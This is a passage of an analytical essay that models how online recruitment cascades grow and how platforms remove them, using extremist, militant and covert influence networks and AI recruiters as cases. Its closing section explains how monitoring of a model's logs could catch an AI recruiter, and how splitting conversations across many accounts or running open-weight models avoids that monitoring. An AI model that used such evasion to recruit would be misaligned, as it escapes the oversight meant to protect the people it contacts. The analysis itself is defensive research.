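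ProPublica's *Facebook Hosted Surge of Misinformation and Insurrection Threats* finds that removals of political groups also slowed noticeably in the nine weeks before the Capitol attack, based on estimated removal dates for about 2,000 public American groups. The groups that survived therefore had longer to recruit. Meanwhile, Kremer and her mother used the ban to rally supporters on a bus tour across the country.

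### How much time a takedown buys

If a takedown removes a share x of a cascade's members and the rest keep recruiting as before, the cascade loses

log₂(1/(1 − x))

doublings. Removing 90% costs it about 3.3 doublings, and removing 99% costs about 6.6. (The regrowth formulas here are derived for illustration and are not published results.) A 90% takedown bought a little over three weeks in the earlier example with weekly doubling. With doubling every nine hours, as in the main Stop the Steal group near its end, it would buy only 30 hours.

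Removing a group may scatter its members without removing their accounts. Suppose that a share f of them reach a replacement group, which lasts for a time T before the platform removes it too. In each round, the network's size changes by a factor of

f × 2^(T/D)

If 10% of members reach the replacement group, the network shrinks from one round to the next only if each replacement lasts less than 3.3 doubling times. If an email list or a spare group brings back half the members, the platform must remove the replacement within one doubling time for the network to shrink. A platform that waits for every new group to accumulate violations may easily take longer.

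Platforms can also remove accounts continuously. If accounts last an average time τ, the platform removes a fraction 1/τ of them per unit of time, and the cascade shrinks only if this exceeds r. The condition is

τ < 1/r = D/ln 2 ≈ 1.44D

Here D is the doubling time without any removals. If every account faces the same constant risk of removal, half must be removed within one doubling time. With a D of one week, the mean account life must therefore be less than about ten days. If half of the removed accounts return immediately and resume recruiting, the limit falls to five days.

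Returning members may do less damage than this suggests because they have to find their contacts again, or more if the ban has made them angrier. The calculation also depends on who is removed, since losing a super-inviter can slow growth much more than losing an ordinary member.

### Did Facebook stop Patriot Party?

Facebook treated Patriot Party as a movement instead of waiting for each of its groups to break enough rules. Engineers made the party's content harder to share, reduced the visibility of its groups and restricted its super-inviters. Facebook's limits on the groups people flocked to after a removal were an attempt to lower f and lengthen D in the formula above.

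Outside counts cast doubt on the claim in an internal Facebook memo that the company had managed to "nip terms like Patriot Party in the bud before mass adoption". Tech Transparency Project's *Facebook Home to Militant ‘Patriot Party’ Movement* identifies 51 groups with 90,420 members on 20 January 2021. A group created on 17 January gained 105,000 members in eight days before Facebook removed it.

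The comparison below uses the same method as before to estimate its doubling time.

| | Main Stop the Steal group | Patriot Party group |
|---|---|---|
| Members at removal | 360,000 | 105,000 |
| Time before removal | 23 hours | About 8 days |
| Average doubling time from 1 founder | 1.2 hours | 12 hours |
| Average doubling time from 100 members | 1.9 hours | 19 hours |
| Doublings from 1 founder | 18.5 | 16.7 |

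Facebook took eight times as long to remove the Patriot Party group as it had taken to remove Stop the Steal, but acted after only slightly fewer doublings. Faster removal therefore cannot explain the difference in size, though the restrictions may have slowed the Patriot Party group's growth before Facebook removed it.

The movement also predated January. One public Patriot Party group dated from 13 November, and BuzzFeed News describes a private group with about 23,500 members by the end of December. Tech Transparency Project found that Facebook was still recommending Patriot Party pages to people who had liked similar ones, while blocking searches for the party's hashtag. Facebook removed some groups piecemeal after 20 January, but dozens were still active at the beginning of February.

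Trump's changing position offers another explanation for both the growth and the decline. On 19 January the Wall Street Journal reported that he had discussed founding a party and wanted to call it the Patriot Party, according to Political Wire's *Trump Has Discussed Starting a New Political Party* (2021). On 25 January his campaign, Donald J. Trump for President, disavowed a fundraising committee of that name in *Miscellaneous Text (FEC Form 99)* (2021). Bloomberg's *Trump Campaign Disavows Notice Linking Him to Patriot Party* (2021) reports that an adviser confirmed he had no plans for a third party.

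Facebook removed the group of 105,000 within days of the disavowal, so potential recruits lost both their largest group and their most likely leader. Stop the Steal also had a disputed election to rally around while votes were still being counted, whereas Patriot Party was asking people to leave the Republican Party.

Some organisers agreed that Facebook had hurt them. Larry Glenn, the treasurer of one Patriot Party organisation, told the Wall Street Journal that the organisation had grown mainly because of Facebook and was dormant after the platform removed its group. He had reason to blame Facebook rather than the party's lack of appeal, but his account of how the organisation grew makes it plausible that the removal hurt it.

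Facebook's staff thought that removing Stop the Steal groups might have helped Patriot Party by eliminating a competitor. Members of the removed groups went on to join other groups, about 20% of which were Patriot Party groups. But among members of the Patriot Party groups that Facebook acted against, only 6.5% had belonged to a Stop the Steal group that it also acted against. Most of Patriot Party's growth therefore seems to have come from elsewhere, although these figures leave out groups that Facebook never acted against.

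The evidence supports a narrower claim than the memo's. Restrictions probably made it harder for Patriot Party to recruit, but the size of the effect can't be measured without a comparable movement that Facebook did not restrict. The Stop the Steal group also faced invitation limits, and it had grown about ten times as fast as Patriot Party.

Early action also carries a greater risk of suppressing legitimate politics. Founding a party broke no Facebook rule, and some employees worried about interfering with a grassroots movement. Matt Perault, a former director of public policy at the company, told the Wall Street Journal that he was sceptical of predicting which movements would cause harm and restricting them in advance. Other employees preferred to slow the spread of all viral content, which would not require choosing between movements. Executives mostly rejected that approach, partly because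 they feared people would use Facebook less.

### ISIS supporters on VKontakte

Facebook shut down groups supporting the jihadist organisation Islamic State (ISIS) almost as soon as they appeared, so Johnson, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *New Online Ecology of Adversarial Aggregates*, studied VKontakte, a Russia-based social network where such groups lasted longer. They searched for hashtags in several languages and followed links between groups until they found no new ones. Between January and August 2015, they found 196 pro-ISIS groups with 108,086 individual followers.

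A group's size typically followed a shark-fin curve, rising as people joined and dropping abruptly when police, hackers or moderators shut the group down. The researchers modelled this with two processes. At each step, a group gains followers or merges with another group with probability ν_coal, and a group is shut down with probability ν_frag, returning its followers to the pool of potential recruits. A group's chance of being involved in either process is proportional to its size.

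The model counts "follows", so a person who follows three groups counts three times. Let N be the total number of follows that people are willing to make, and n_s the number of groups with s follows. Since all follows, used or unused, add up to N, the published equation simplifies to

dn_s/dt = (ν_coal/N²) Σ k(s − k) n_k n_(s−k) − (2ν_coal + ν_frag) s n_s/N

where the sum runs from k = 1 to s − 1. The first term counts smaller groups combining into one of size s. The second counts groups that stop being that size because they have grown, merged or shut down.

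Over time, the number of groups of size s becomes proportional to s^(−2.5), a pattern called a power law. A group ten times as large is then about 316 times as rare. The VKontakte data were consistent with a power law with an exponent of 2.33, which makes such a group about 214 times as rare.

The model predicts that the groups will combine into one enormous group if the shutdown rate falls below

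1/(N ln N)

If N is 134,857, the largest number of follows recorded on one day, the threshold is about one shutdown in every 1.6 million steps. N should be larger, because it also includes people who might join but haven't. To use the threshold, an agency would have to convert the model's steps into days.

Propaganda can spread throughout the network if the shutdown rate is below a second threshold, ν_coal × p/q, where p is the chance that one follower passes it to another and q is the chance that a follower loses interest. The ratio p/q plays a similar role to R. Each shutdown breaks connections through which followers would have shared the propaganda, so more contagious material requires more frequent shutdowns to contain it.

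The size distribution gives the model some support, but it does not confirm either threshold. To test them, researchers would need to observe the network at shutdown rates on both sides of the predicted limit. The exponent also stays at 2.5 in many variations of the model, so matching it cannot show which variation is right. In the model, shutdown always returns followers to the pool and they never give up, so it may underestimate the benefits of a takedown that frightens people or makes them lose touch.

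Johnson and colleagues' model also predicts that, when each shutdown takes resources, breaking up small groups works better than targeting the largest ones. This supports acting before a group grows large, but they did not test the prediction in an experiment on VKontakte.

Some groups adapted to the pressure. About 15% changed their names, 7% switched between public and followers-only visibility, and 4% disappeared and returned under another identity with most of the same followers. If 60% of followers return, a group needs only about 0.74 doublings to recover its old size. But only about eight of the 196 groups returned this way, and the search may have missed others whose new identity hid the connection.

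Groups that adapted generally lasted longer and grew larger. As with the phishing sites that changed their appearance, the longer life may explain the changes rather than result from them. But groups that came back under a new identity lasted about 10% less time than groups that made no changes. The researchers think these groups were under unusually heavy pressure and would otherwise have disappeared much sooner.

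### ISIS supporters on Twitter and Telegram

Evidence from Twitter suggests that repeated suspensions can stop a network from recovering. J. M. Berger and Heather Perez reported in *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter* (2016) that the network of English-speaking ISIS supporters they could readily find stayed small during the second half of 2015. Users who kept returning after suspensions lost large numbers of followers, so counting a returning account as a full recovery would have overstated regrowth.

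A visible network can also shrink because its members are hiding better. Johnson and colleagues raised this possibility in discussing the reported decline in open ISIS support since the summer of 2015. Supporters who avoided familiar hashtags or moved to private channels would disappear from researchers' counts even if they remained active. But hiding also hinders recruitment, because it makes supporters harder for new people to find.

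*Disrupting Daesh* (Conway et al., 2019) compared Twitter accounts that supported ISIS with accounts that supported other jihadist groups. About 65% of the pro-ISIS accounts tracked in 2017 lasted less than 70 days, compared with fewer than 20% of the others. If the risk of suspension was constant, half the pro-ISIS accounts disappeared within about 46 days. By the rule above, suspensions at that rate could contain a cascade only if it took longer than about 46 days to double, assuming nobody returned. For the other jihadist accounts, the doubling time would have to be longer than seven months.

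The pro-ISIS network nevertheless struggled. It may have been growing slowly anyway, especially as ISIS was losing territory in Iraq and Syria. Suspensions may also have hurt the network beyond removing accounts, because returning users had to rebuild their audiences. If either explanation is right, Twitter's approach would be less effective against a fast cascade whose members had another way to find each other.

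In November 2019 Telegram worked with Europol, the EU's police agency, to remove many ISIS channels and accounts within a few days. Amarasingam, Maher and Winter found in *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* (2021) that the operation seriously reduced the lifespan and reach of jihadist networks on the app. Supporters tried several other messaging services.

Removing many channels together probably helped because followers of a removed channel may find the link to its replacement in another channel, which is harder when most of the others are gone too. The same approach might have worked better against Stop the Steal than removing its groups one at a time. Measuring the full effect would also require counting people who moved elsewhere, since activity on Telegram could fall faster than the total number of supporters.

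### What investigations of 764 can show

Some recent networks are even harder to count. One is 764, a loose network of online groups that a teenager in Texas founded in 2021. Its members befriend children and blackmail them into producing sexual images, harming themselves or abusing animals. Some victims later take part in abusing others, so the network can grow as a cascade, although "recruit" is a misleading word for people who were coerced.

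In May 2025 the FBI told ABC News that it had more than 250 investigations connected with the network and that all 55 of its field offices were involved. This shows that the problem was widespread in the United States, but not how many members the network had. An investigation may uncover several members or a suspect who turns out not to belong, and some investigations may concern people who know each other. The investigations may also miss members who are abroad or whom no one has reported.

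A rise in investigations could mean that the network was growing, that more parents had heard of it, or that the FBI had assigned more agents. It could also lag behind the network's growth by months. If agents could open only 20 cases a month, the total would rise by 20 a month whether membership was doubling or falling, as long as there were enough suspects.

The case files could be more informative than the total. If investigators recorded when each suspect joined and who brought them in, they could estimate generation times and look for super-inviters. They would have to correct for undercounting the newest members, whom they are least likely to have identified yet. Otherwise, recruitment would appear to be slowing in recent months even if it was accelerating.

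## Coordinated inauthentic behaviour: long lives and small audiences

Some of the longest-lived networks on social media recruit hardly anyone. Meta uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for networks of accounts that work together and mislead others about who they are. Its published cases are mostly covert influence operations, which governments, contractors or political activists run to sway opinion. Detection looks slow because several of these operations have lasted for years, but often few real people were paying attention to them.

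### Growth that depends on the operators

Unlike a recruitment cascade, an influence operation grows through the effort of staff, who create or buy its accounts. Real people may follow the network's pages, but following takes one click and does not make them recruiters.

A slow response therefore does much less harm. Suppose operators add accounts at a steady pace, and investigators take six months to notice the network and another six to remove it. The network doubles once between detection and removal, while a cascade that doubled weekly would double 26 times in those six months if enough people were willing to join.

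This changes if followers start bringing in others. If operators add A followers a week, and the followers' own recruiting makes the total grow at rate r, the number after t weeks is

N(t) = (A/r)(e^(rt) − 1)

Suppose, as our own illustration, that operators add 100 followers each week and recruiting would double the total every ten weeks. The total would reach about 1,440 after ten weeks, compared with 1,000 from the operators' work alone, and about 51,600 after a year, compared with 5,200. The two kinds of growth look similar at first, and a single count at the time of removal is not enough to tell them apart.

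Operators appear to have bought much of their growth with adverts. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a network in Africa, probably working for Russians, that spent about $107,300 on adverts, or 17 cents for each of its roughly 621,400 Page followers. The same calculation gives 21 cents for a network run by Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator, and 16 cents for a Chinese network aimed at Taiwan, both described in Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), and 12 cents for a network run from France and Spain, described in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026).

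Meta does not say how many of these followers came through adverts, and other networks do not fit the pattern. An Israeli network had about 248,000 Instagram followers after spending about $100, while a Russian one spent $6,400 and had at most 400 followers.

### How investigators find a network

Investigators look for signs that supposedly unrelated accounts are run by the same people. *Beyond Content* (2026) argues that the timing and structure of an account's activity are steadier clues than what it posts, because operators can easily reword a message. The African network's operators ran near-identical adverts, often within two days of each other, and disguised words in the same way, writing "fr@nce" for France.

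Shared links can also reveal a network. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) identified 40 accounts on X that posted unusually similar sets of links between May and July 2024, before the American election. By 1 July, more than 500 accounts had shared the same suspicious websites. The others may have been real people who had taken up the material, which would mean the operation was spreading. Or they may have been operators' accounts that the method missed, in which case the operation was larger than it looked.

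Technical traces can connect networks that were active years apart. Endless Mayfly is an Iranian operation that began in 2013, and Meta first removed some of its accounts in 2018. In early 2024, its operators moved many of their websites to new internet addresses at the same time, apparently to hide them, but this showed which sites belonged together. Unusual details in the sites' design then led Meta to a web designer who had run a central part of the original network.

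Other cases start with a tip from another company. Google's analysts alerted Meta to part of an Iranian network described in Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). OpenAI gave Meta information about the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank also covered in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The companies see different parts of an operation, since OpenAI can read what operators ask its chatbot to write and Meta can see the accounts that post it.

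Investigators who have found a few accounts may have good reason to wait before removing them, because acting at once warns the operators while the rest of the network is still hidden. Meta's automated systems detected one Iranian network early enough for staff to watch it build fake American personas and try to attract an audience. Meta does not say how long they watched, or whether they delayed the removal on purpose. After the removal, the operators soon returned with hastily made accounts that did little except comment, and Meta removed those as well. Waiting does little harm when a network has no real audience, but it would do much more during a cascade.

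### How long networks last

Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of how long whole networks survive before removal. The *CIB & ATP Enforcement Intelligence Dashboard*, an unofficial database, covers 214 operations that Meta disclosed between 2018 and 2025. It lists their origins, targets, tactics and advertising spending, but not their lifetimes.

The ages of individual accounts are a poor substitute. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) found that 65% of the bots it studied began operating more than a year after they were created, many of them just after Twitter had purged others. Operators apparently keep spare accounts, so creation dates make an operation look older than it is. End dates are also uncertain because Twitter did not reveal when it suspended an account. *How does Twitter account moderation work?*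 (Pierri et al., 2022) instead used the date of the last tweet by or directed at the account, which understates the account's lifespan if those tweets stopped before the suspension.

A few disclosures say when an operation began. The table combines Meta's cases with two from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The companies rarely publish removal dates, so the third column shows the disclosure date. Follower totals combine Facebook and Instagram, so they may count some people twice.

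| Network | First known activity | Disclosed | Removed | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger (Russia) | By 2022 | 2022; still active in 2026 | Repeated removals | Builds no audience |
| Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan | 2022 | March 2026 | 727 accounts, 3 Pages | 38,000 |
| Iranian network with fake American personas | 2024, on X | March 2026 | 302 accounts, 2 Pages | 41,000 |
| Ruposters (Russia) | Early 2025 | March 2026 | 87 accounts, 134 Pages | 274,000 |
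| "No Bell" (Russia), aimed at Africa | August 2025 | February 2026 | 37 accounts, 29 Pages | 30,000 |
| "Trolling Stone", aimed at Argentina | October 2025 | February 2026 | ChatGPT accounts | A few hundred per Page |

No Bell lasted at most seven months, the Ruposters network perhaps a little over a year, and the network aimed at Azerbaijan three to four years. Meta's description of a Russian network in Africa matches OpenAI's description of No Bell so closely that the two are almost certainly the same. The companies do not say when they discovered these networks, so readers cannot separate the time before detection from the response delay.

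Doppelganger is the most persistent Russian operation that Meta has reported, but its individual adverts are very short-lived. By late 2024 it was running large numbers of crude adverts, mainly in Germany, France and Israel. Meta says its systems typically block them before anyone sees them. The adverts stopped in late January 2026 for more than a month, then returned in March, aimed at Hungary's election. Meta does not explain the pause. Organisations behind Doppelganger have also started separate campaigns, one of which attracted up to 20,000 followers before Armenia's election in June 2026.

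### The Breakout Scale

Follower and view counts are an unreliable measure of influence, partly because fake accounts can inflate them. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) proposed judging influence by whether an operation's message had spread beyond the community where its operators first planted it. His scale has six categories, and an operation can move up or down it over time.

| Category | How far the message has spread | Example |
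|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further | Spamouflage, as of 2020 |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media | An Endless Mayfly story about Qatar that Reuters briefly reported |
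| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | The musician Roger Waters's false claim about Syrian rescue workers |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | The leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016 |

Spamouflage, a network that supports the Chinese government, mixed political posts with spam on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. It had hundreds of accounts, but Nimmo found that all the reactions to its posts came from the network itself. More recently, OpenAI put a China-linked cluster it calls "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One.

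An operation can be placed in a high category without having recruited many people. Trolling Stone defended an alleged Russian cult leader after his arrest in Argentina, and its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI still placed it at the low end of Category Four because Argentinian news sites had published some of its articles. No Bell got the same rating after African news sites ran articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", an academic who does not seem to exist. A group could also recruit hundreds of thousands of people and stay in Category One if they all belonged to one community. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* finds that the scale suits operations that try to go viral better than it suits others.

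### Real people who do not know whom they are helping

Some operations recruit real people, usually by hiding who is behind the work. The African network with 621,400 followers relied on local freelancers who managed social media pages for a living, some of whom advertised on the job site Upwork. In most cases, Meta had no evidence that the freelancers knew they were working for Russians. The freelancers brought established accounts and local knowledge, which made the pages harder to recognise as part of a foreign operation.

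When Meta removed these managers, the operators quickly replaced them, and some managers came back with fake accounts. This kind of hiring can keep an operation running for a long time, but it becomes a cascade only if freelancers recruit other freelancers. Meta believes that these freelancers worked independently and took instructions from the centre, so the operation could probably grow only as fast as its organisers found people and money.

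A warning might do more here than a takedown, because a freelancer who discovers the real client can quit and tell others in the trade. Meta published the case partly so that freelancers would look more carefully at who was hiring them.

Operators can also use people without hiring them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes fake personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants used to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The Chinese network aimed at Taiwan invited followers to send anonymous complaints about public affairs, which gave it material from real Taiwanese people.

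On 21 May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts, organised two opposing rallies in Houston, one against an Islamic centre and one in its defence. According to Nimmo, fewer than a dozen people came to the first and about 60 to the second, and nobody was hurt. The Russian role became public in November 2017, 18 months after the rallies.

### Does obscurity explain their survival?

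If networks survive because few people notice them, those that attract more attention should disappear sooner. The three cases with known dates loosely fit this prediction. The network aimed at Azerbaijan lasted longest and gained roughly 1,000 followers a month, compared with at least 4,000 for No Bell and nearly 20,000 for Ruposters. But three cases are weak evidence, and they differ in many other ways, including their budgets.

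Ruposters is also a partial counterexample. Meta says its network had "significant organic reach", meaning that many people saw its posts without paid promotion, yet the network may have run for about a year. Meta had already reported on Ruposters in August 2024, so it knew whom to look for.

Follower counts may exaggerate how much attention the others received. The Iranian network with fake American personas had 41,000 Instagram followers but negligible engagement from real communities. Its own 302 accounts could have made up only a tiny fraction of those followers. The rest may have been fake accounts from elsewhere, or real people who followed and then took no interest.

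Nimmo gives a reason to expect faster exposure once real communities take up an operation's message. He observes that operations seldom stay in Category Three for long, because a story that spreads across several platforms tends to attract technology journalists. However, a journalist can notice a message without recognising who is behind it. In January 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* included tweets from two Internet Research Agency accounts in an article as if they came from ordinary Americans, which gave the popular accounts a larger audience before they were exposed.

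Obscurity is therefore a good explanation for the long lives of Doppelganger and of Spamouflage as Nimmo found it. Both networks had few readers and grew little, so their survival is not evidence that platforms responded too slowly to keep up with growth. For the same reason, it is not evidence that platforms could keep up with a network whose followers recruit others.

### Networks missing from the record

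The most successful operations may be the ones that nobody has found. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) examined about 7,900 active Twitter accounts that resembled or interacted with a Turkish network that Twitter had already removed. A year after the researchers first collected these accounts, Twitter had suspended 31% of them. The rest may have belonged to innocent users or to operators Twitter had not yet caught.

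Published figures can also understate a successful operation. Meta has revised its rules to help real communities stay online when an operation has targeted them or taken them over. If a slogan planted by fake accounts caught on among real people, Meta could remove the fake accounts and leave the movement online. The published follower count would then cover only the removed accounts and pages, not the people the movement had recruited since.

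Companies also choose which cases to publish. Meta says its reports do not cover all its enforcement, and it has moved from quarterly to twice-yearly publication. When Meta says it removed a network before the network had built a real audience, it is judging its own work. Vetted researchers could check such claims using the material Meta shares with them from removed networks, but most outsiders cannot. Meta's figures also leave out audiences on other platforms, and many of these operations used several.

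Companies could estimate how many networks they miss by comparing what each had found before exchanging tips. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. In an invented example, Meta has found 20 networks and OpenAI ten, with five on both lists, so Meta has found half of OpenAI's. If it has also found half of all networks, there are 40 in total, including 15 that neither company has found. The estimate would probably be too low, because a network that is hard for one company to find is likely to be hard for the other.

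## What AI recruiters and AI detection change

An AI system can approach many more people than a human organiser can, and it keeps going after refusals. Like advertising, its direct recruitment adds people to a cascade in proportion to the effort. To raise the growth rate, the system has to get its recruits to bring in more people or to start recruiting sooner. Defenders can use AI too, and the company that supplies the recruiter's model may have a record of every approach.

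### Persuading strangers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. The AI models moved opinions on British policy questions by about 14 percentage points, relative to a chat about a neutral topic. Elite debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash bonuses, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers moved them by 6.9.

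Giving money is closer to joining a group than changing one's mind is. In the last experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI model raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence. That threefold advantage probably overstates what a recruiter would gain, because people either join or don't, whereas donations vary in size. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Each extra donor could add at most £1, so extra donors account for at most 6.0 pence of the 14.7-pence difference, and larger gifts account for the rest.

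The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. An AI recruiter posing as a human would need similar limits, because sending 294 words almost instantly would suggest it wasn't human. It would still be as persuasive as a coached debater, and could hold as many conversations at once as its operator could pay for.

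By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. How much this would slow a cascade depends on when the effect faded. At a constant rate, half of it would disappear in about three and a half months, too slowly to matter much if recruits invite their friends within a week. If most of it disappeared in the first few days, many recruits would lose interest before inviting anyone.

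The participants were also paid for their conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas fewer than 1% of people who saw the advert for a paid political chat wrote even two messages.

### Helping recruits to recruit

People who already know the potential recruit have an advantage over strangers. On Facebook, personal nominations were at least ten times as effective per exposure as posts that people merely saw. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers and note that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders the audience knows and trusts. An AI recruiter would therefore probably gain more by helping its recruits approach their friends than by approaching those friends itself.

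Coaching did little to make the debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Ordinary recruits have more to learn than elite debaters, so coaching might help them more. The experiment prevented copying and pasting, but a real recruit could send what the AI had written.

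An AI's help with persistence may matter more than its help with arguments. At an assumed success rate of 2%, gaining one recruit means about 50 refusals, which few volunteers would put up with. But a recruit who lets an AI write to an assumed 150 contacts would bring in three people without having to read the refusals. Later recruits from the same circle of friends would bring in fewer, because the AI would already have written to many of their contacts.

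### Faster replies, human hesitation

Organisers control part of the generation time, such as how long they take to answer questions and admit newcomers. The rest depends on the recruit, who may hesitate, talk it over with a partner, or wait for a good moment to mention the group to a friend. AI can eliminate much of the organisers' delay but little of the recruit's. If organisers account for two days of a seven-day generation time and R is 2, the most that faster software can do is cut the doubling time from seven days to five.

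AI could make more difference to groups that vet their members. If an organiser can interview 20 people a day, a cascade that doubles weekly reaches that limit at about 200 members, when it is gaining about 20 a day. After that, the group grows by only 20 a day, however many people want to join. An AI that conducts hundreds of interviews at once would remove this limit. Secretive groups, which are the hardest to detect, are also the most likely to vet people.

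### Hiring and pestering people

Some AI agents already offer people work. In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a website where agents can pay people to run physical errands. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that more than 130 people signed up on the first night and that Liteplo claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours. By December, RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 profiles.

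On these figures, the number of users grew about 77-fold in the first two days and 79-fold in the next ten months. The early growth is weak evidence of a cascade, because Liteplo was promoting the site heavily on X. It suggests that people willing to work for an AI are easy to find, although creating a profile takes little effort.

Soon after the launch, the site had about 80 active agents for more than 81,000 registered people, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. In October, *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) still described the site's success as symbolic. The article shows a person in Budapest holding a sign that reads "An AI hired me for this job".

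It is also unclear how often an AI decides by itself to hire someone. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* notes that humans often appear to set up or test the tasks. Banyan Hill's *Is RentAHuman the Future of Labor?*, an investor newsletter, cites a study of 303 job postings, about 32% of which came through software interfaces or agent protocols. But a person can post a job with a script, so some of those postings may not have been an agent's own decision.

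Persistence takes an AI agent almost no effort, but it annoys people and so makes them more likely to report the approach. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, Reece Rogers of WIRED signed up to work for AI agents at $5 an hour, and none contacted him until he began applying for jobs. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. Rogers described his experience in a magazine.

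None of the tasks in these accounts involved recruiting more workers. An AI that paid for recruits, as MIT's balloon team did, might not need much money. At $25 each, the median payment in the study that Banyan Hill cites, recruiting the 800 members in the standard example would cost $20,000. Investigators could also use the payments to link members to each other.

### Invented members

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of swarms of AI agents that coordinate by themselves, infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder and Badji, 2026) distinguishes these from operations in which people use AI to produce content or manage fake personas centrally. It reports no clear evidence yet that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, although the technology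 needed is becoming more accessible.

Fabricated consensus would help a cascade most when people join only after meeting several members. In the earlier example, where people need two contacts, the number joining each day is proportional to the square of the membership. If a group of 100 adds 100 invented members, outsiders meet twice as many apparent members and join four times as fast. If the group would otherwise start growing at 5.8% a day, as in that example, its real membership would double in about three days instead of nearly nine.

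This calculation is an illustration, not a published result. It assumes that outsiders meet the invented members as often as the real ones and cannot tell them apart. The effect should be weaker if people wait for their own friends to join, because an invented member is a stranger to everyone. It also shrinks as real members come to outnumber invented ones. Swarms could therefore matter most at the start, when many cascades die out.

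### Chatbot personas that users pass on

Some chatbot users have tried to spread an AI persona to other people. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, examined hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners believed they had "awakened" a persona in their chatbot. Many then posted "seeds", prompts designed to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few seeds, and they worked about half the time. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started the conversation with a seed.

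CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30% of cases led to a project, such as spreading the persona. If only those users recruited, each would have to bring in more than 3.3 others on average for R to exceed 1. The true share is probably lower, because users who promote a persona in public are much easier to find than those who keep it to themselves.

Lopez's evidence cannot be used to estimate R because it comes from one person's informal search, with no systematic sample or count of the people who saw a seed and ignored it. A comment on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* argues that predicting how far a persona will spread requires understanding why people choose to pass it on. *Persona Parasitology* calls the language of parasitism used for these personas fairly descriptive so far, and asks what it predicts.

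The timing suggests that recruitment did not cause the initial boom. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April, days after a ChatGPT update on 27 March that Lopez considers the main cause. In Lopez's typical case, the persona appeared in April, the user introduced it on Reddit in May, and they began spreading seeds in June. Lopez cautions that the timing varies a lot and that the stages do not always come in this order. If users took a month or two to start recruiting, they could not have caused a boom within days, whereas an update that reached many users at once could. Seeds may have brought people in later.

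Moderators of ordinary forums quickly shut down the posts, but users often responded by creating their own forums. The company that runs the chatbot may be able to do more. Lopez traces the vast majority of cases to one model, GPT-4o, so changing that model could reach most potential recruits at once, just as a filter can stop every copy of a worm. The change would not reach users who had already moved their personas to other companies' models.

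### How an AI recruiter gives itself away

An AI that contacts strangers in bulk is likely to provoke reports early, because most of them will refuse. Careful targeting reduces this risk, and an AI that can read thousands of public profiles could make such targeting much easier.

People may also not notice when an AI deceives them. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with participants' sense that the persuader had lied (r = 0.05). Someone who turns down a dishonest recruiter may therefore see nothing to report.

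The company that runs the model may be better placed to notice recruitment, because its logs can include successful approaches as well as refusals. Suppose its monitoring flags one approach in a thousand, whatever the outcome. An AI with a 2% success rate would then gain about 20 recruits on average before the first flag. It would gain about as many before the first report if refusers reported at the same rate. (This is an illustration, not a published result.) But the logs do not cover members who recruit without the AI's help. An operator can also avoid the logs by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers.

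False alarms are a serious problem at this scale. A monitor that wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 10,000 would raise about 100,000 false alarms across a billion conversations. If a recruiter held 1,000 of those conversations and the monitor flagged half of them, only about one alarm in 200 would be real.

Counting flags by account helps a lot. An innocent account with 1,000 conversations would average 0.1 false flags, and if errors were independent, its chance of getting five or more would be less than one in ten million. The recruiter's account would reach five after about ten conversations. Errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a charity's fundraising chatbot might trigger the monitor repeatedly for the same innocent reason. A recruiter could also spread the conversations over 1,000 accounts, and investigators would have to connect them through shared wording,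 timing or payments.

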